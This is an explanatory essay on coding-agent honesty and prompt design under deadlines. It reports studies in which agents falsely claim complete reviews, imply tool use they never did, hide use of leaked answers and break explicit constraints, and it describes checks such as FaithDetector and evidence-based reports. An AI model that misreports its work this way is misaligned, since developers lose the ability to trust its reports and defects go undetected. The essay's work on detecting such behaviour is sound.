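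In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false claims under controlled conditions. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and nothing was broken or missing. The researchers then checked which files the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

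| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and said so | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

The prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped the review, but this general request didn't prevent false accounts. At most 47% of the claims of a complete review were true, and the share was that high only if every agent that covered all the files made the claim.

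The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more (77%), but they had warned their users that the review was incomplete.

These rates are probably higher than those in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. None of the prompts mentioned a deadline, so the study provides a baseline but doesn't measure the effect of urgency.

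AI developers' own tests can make their models look much more honest. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the document describing the model's testing, reports dishonest code summaries at a rate of 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to an agency's blog (Digital Applied, 2026). In the file reviews, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. The two tests pose different problems, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

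The same card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, describes a test in which users asked models to run code or read a file without giving them a tool to do it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 responded honestly to 87% of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.8 to 95%. In the remaining cases, the model led the user to believe it had used a tool. Anthropic built the test from prompts that an older Claude model had failed, so it is harder than ordinary use.

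One possible cause is training that rewards a convincing report as much as finished work. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 94% of their incomplete reviews.

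### What a follow-up question can bring out

subaud argues that asking Claude whether it cut corners is useless "because Claude can't tell", and supports this with a study that Anthropic published in October 2025. In subaud's summary, researchers inserted concepts directly into the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1 and tested whether the model noticed them. It succeeded only about 20% of the time in the best setting.

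That study tested introspection, meaning a model's knowledge of its own internal state, so it has little bearing on an agent's reports about finished code. An agent can find out whether a parser supports continuation lines by opening the file and testing it, which requires no introspection. Poor introspection is a better reason to doubt an agent's account of why it left something out or whether the deadline affected it.

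There is also evidence that agents can admit what they have done when asked. Anthropic gave Claude models problems to solve on its internal systems and deliberately made it easy for answers to leak. When asked in a follow-up message, models that had seen leaked information acknowledged it in the vast majority of cases. When not explicitly asked to report leaks, only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 said that leaks existed.

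Some models may internally represent a statement as false while writing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from software that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some conversations, the descriptions suggested that the model internally represented facts it had invented as fabrications. Monitoring had already flagged these conversations, and most came from an early version of the model, so they don't show how common this is.

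Asking a follow-up question is worthwhile, but it can only reveal omissions that the agent can identify. If the agent misread a requirement, as subaud's parser agent may have done, it will mistakenly report again that everything is finished. "Run an import, interrupt it halfway and show me the customer count" would be a better check than "Did you implement the undo step?", because the result doesn't depend on the agent's memory or interpretation.

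The wording of the question may matter too. When a prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention in their final explanations that they had used it. A developer who wants to hear about omissions should probably ask for "anything unfinished or unchecked" and avoid words like "cheating" or "laziness". This is an inference from a test about leaks, as nobody has compared how these wordings affect whether agents report missing features.

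### Checks that don't rely on the agent's word

Hidden tests and separate reviewers have the gaps described earlier, but they work the same way whether a problem comes from a deadline, a vague request or an ordinary mistake. Developers can therefore use them without knowing whether urgency does any harm.

A third check compares the report with the record of commands and edits. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and look for evidence of each one. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked it simply to find any unfaithful claims.

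| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims tested were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed around 60 of these and the simple request around 195. Telling a reviewer what to look for may therefore be worth the effort, although the study doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. The team warns that the labels and the detector may share errors.

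A detector like this checks only what the report claims, so if an agent says nothing about the undo step, the detector has no false statement to find. Yang and colleagues recognise a related problem in training, where rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. A report that has to cover every requirement by name closes this gap.

Delegating work to subagents doesn't provide an independent check. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents. Agents with subagents covered all the files more often, but when they missed some, 83% to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. The researchers also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. These subagents did the work rather than reviewing it, but a developer who uses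 one as a reviewer should read its findings directly.

### Changing the prompt

| Change | Evidence from the deadline experiments | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Add standing quality rules | Two programs scored well above the plain deadline versions | The rules might help just as much without a deadline |
| Leave the deadline out | Small gain on average, and a loss on one of three tasks | It withholds information |
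| Say there is plenty of time | Best average on Sonnet, below the control on Opus | The prompt also asked for quality over speed |
| Say which features may be dropped | None | The agent might drop more than it was allowed to |

Standing rules normally reach subagents as well. A clear rule can be very effective. In the study of score pressure, a ban on using the public answers cut exploitation from 12 runs to 1. But agents also break rules. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the most common problem was an agent violating an explicit constraint, which happened in 38% of episodes. Some agents ignored a request even after the developer had repeated it several times. The 38% is again a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents obey.

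A rule that someone can check, such as "every new feature needs a test", is safer than a general one. A rule like "quality is not negotiable" leaves the agent to decide what quality means.

Of subaud's prompts, the one that mentioned only a blog post came closest to leaving out the deadline. On Sonnet, it scored 0.23 points higher than the deadline prompt across the three tasks, a small gain on a ten-point scale that could be due to chance.

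Falsely telling an agent that there is plenty of time creates another problem. An agent that believes it has days might start a long migration that nobody can finish or undo before the demo. If the benefit in subaud's experiment came from the request for quality, a developer can make that request without misstating the deadline.

Telling an agent which features it may drop has not been tested directly, but it addresses a likely cause of silent cuts. A developer who writes "leave out large-file support if you have to" makes a decision that the agent would otherwise have to guess at. However, the agent may treat permission to drop one feature as a sign that the rest matter less.

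### Trusting and threatening system prompts

A repository of threatening prompts for coding agents has more than 13,000 stars (a form of bookmark) on GitHub. The prompts are known as "PUA", after Chinese slang for emotional manipulation at work. *Trust Over Fear*, the March 2026 study discussed earlier, compared a threat in this style with a trusting alternative called NoPUA. The study's author, WUJI, also publishes and promotes NoPUA.

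In the first experiment, the agent attempted each of the nine tasks once with NoPUA and once with no added prompt. It took a total of 42 investigation steps with NoPUA and 23 without it. WUJI also counted 51 hidden problems with NoPUA and 32 without it, but these counts don't match the study's own totals. The author chose the tasks and decided by hand which problems counted as hidden.

The second experiment, which added the threat, produced 135 task attempts, but the statistical tests compare only five totals per prompt.

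| Average per run of nine tasks | No added prompt | Threat | Trust (NoPUA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 | 30.8 | 48.0 |
| Hidden problems found | 38.6 | 42.4 | 48.2 |

Agents given NoPUA, the trust prompt, found significantly more hidden problems than agents given no added prompt (p = 0.016). They also took more steps than agents given the threat prompt (p = 0.010), but the difference in hidden problems between those two groups was not significant (p = 0.249). The study therefore doesn't establish that trust works better than fear for finding hidden problems, which WUJI names as the main outcome.

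NoPUA's debugging method may have helped more than its trusting words, and WUJI concedes in the discussion that "structure produces rigor". A fairer experiment would give every agent the same method and vary only the tone. Until someone runs one, the study is stronger evidence for giving agents a clear procedure than for expressing trust in them. It provides no evidence about deadlines.

### The cost of asking for too much

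Someone worried about rushed work might instead ask the agent to consider several solutions or to be absolutely certain. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* measured the overhead of such wording across 4,644 runs of seven models on 24 coding tasks. The agents could run some tests themselves, but hidden tests determined whether they had succeeded.

Asking for several approaches in the prompt multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 on the open-weight models. The agents typically worked out about three extra solutions and then discarded them. They succeeded in 95.2% of runs, compared with 96.5% under the ordinary prompt. In a matched comparison, 39 groups of runs had different outcomes under the two prompts, and the ordinary prompt did better in 26 of them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the results show no sign of a benefit and a slight hint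 of harm.

The success rate under the ordinary prompt was already 96.5%, though, which left little room for improvement. The benchmark also contains few tasks where the choice of overall design matters, and comparing approaches seems most likely to help on those tasks. An apparent gain of 4.8 points on harder tasks shrank to 0.4 when the researchers checked it on separate runs.

Demands for certainty made agents reason 1.3 to 1.9 times as much and repeat checks that had already passed. One agent reran a passing test suite six times. Extra checking is only useful if it covers something new, so "test what happens when an import fails halfway" is a better instruction than "be completely sure".

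Telling an agent to stop early is also risky. The study's efficiency prompt, which asked for the smallest sufficient change and gave a rule for stopping, normally did no harm. But when the specification was ambiguous, 3 of 5 runs failed hidden tests, compared with none of 5 under the ordinary prompt. The agents hadn't read a requirements file in the project. Five runs each are too few to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.17), but the failure is easy to understand and easy to prevent by naming the file.

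### Whether to hide a real deadline

If an agent needs ten minutes and the demo is tomorrow, the deadline doesn't affect any decision the agent has to make. Not mentioning the deadline has no downside and may prevent a loss of quality, so the advice to hide it is sound for short, well-specified jobs, even though the evidence of harm is weak.

On longer jobs, however, knowing the deadline can help an agent decide what to do first. Suppose the importer is part of a week's work and the developer has to present something in two hours. An agent that doesn't know this might start by reorganising the database, which is sensible over a week but could leave nothing working for the demo. If it knows about the demo, it can finish the visible parts first and postpone risky changes. Similarly, if the developer has only forty minutes to review the code, the agent has a reason to deliver a change small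 enough to read in that time.

A developer can give the agent most of this information without mentioning time. For example, "Get the basic import working first, and don't change the database structure today" sets the order of work and limits risk without conveying urgency. But the developer has to foresee the choices the agent will face. If the agent unexpectedly has to choose between a quick repair and a two-hour rebuild, it can't take into account a deadline it wasn't told about.

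A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent only about deadlines that constrain it, giving the time and how the deadline affects the work. No experiment has compared stating a deadline plainly with stating it emphatically.

### A sample prompt

This prompt is for the CSV importer with six requirements. No published study has measured whether the prompt, or its combination of elements, improves an agent's work.

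> Build the customer importer described in SPEC.md. Read the whole file before you start. It is 14:00 now, and I will review your work at 16:00 for a demo this evening. All six requirements still apply. Work in this order, and test each part before you start the next: (1) add new customers and skip existing ones; (2) reject rows without a valid email address and save them separately; (3) undo an import that fails partway; (4) handle files too large to fit in memory. If you can't finish by 16:00, you may leave out part 4. Ask me before leaving out anything else. At the end, mark each of the six requirements as done, partly done or not done. For each one, name the test or command you used to check it, and say what you haven't checked.

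The opening gives the agent the current time and a review time, so it doesn't have to work out what "urgent" means. It also names the specification, because agents overlooked a requirements file on the ambiguous task. "All six requirements still apply" is meant to keep the agent from treating the deadline as permission to do less.

The final list calls for evidence alongside each claim. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's prompting documentation already recommends that agents report the commands they ran and the results. The researchers suggest that agents also state the conditions of each check and what remains unverified. In their study, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it then hung. The researchers suggest correcting the agent's statement to report the successful test and add that startup in the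 real program "remains to be checked".

An agent can still fill in this list falsely, as the file reviews show. But a developer with only a few minutes can pick the requirement whose absence would do the most damage, probably the undo step, and run the test listed for it.
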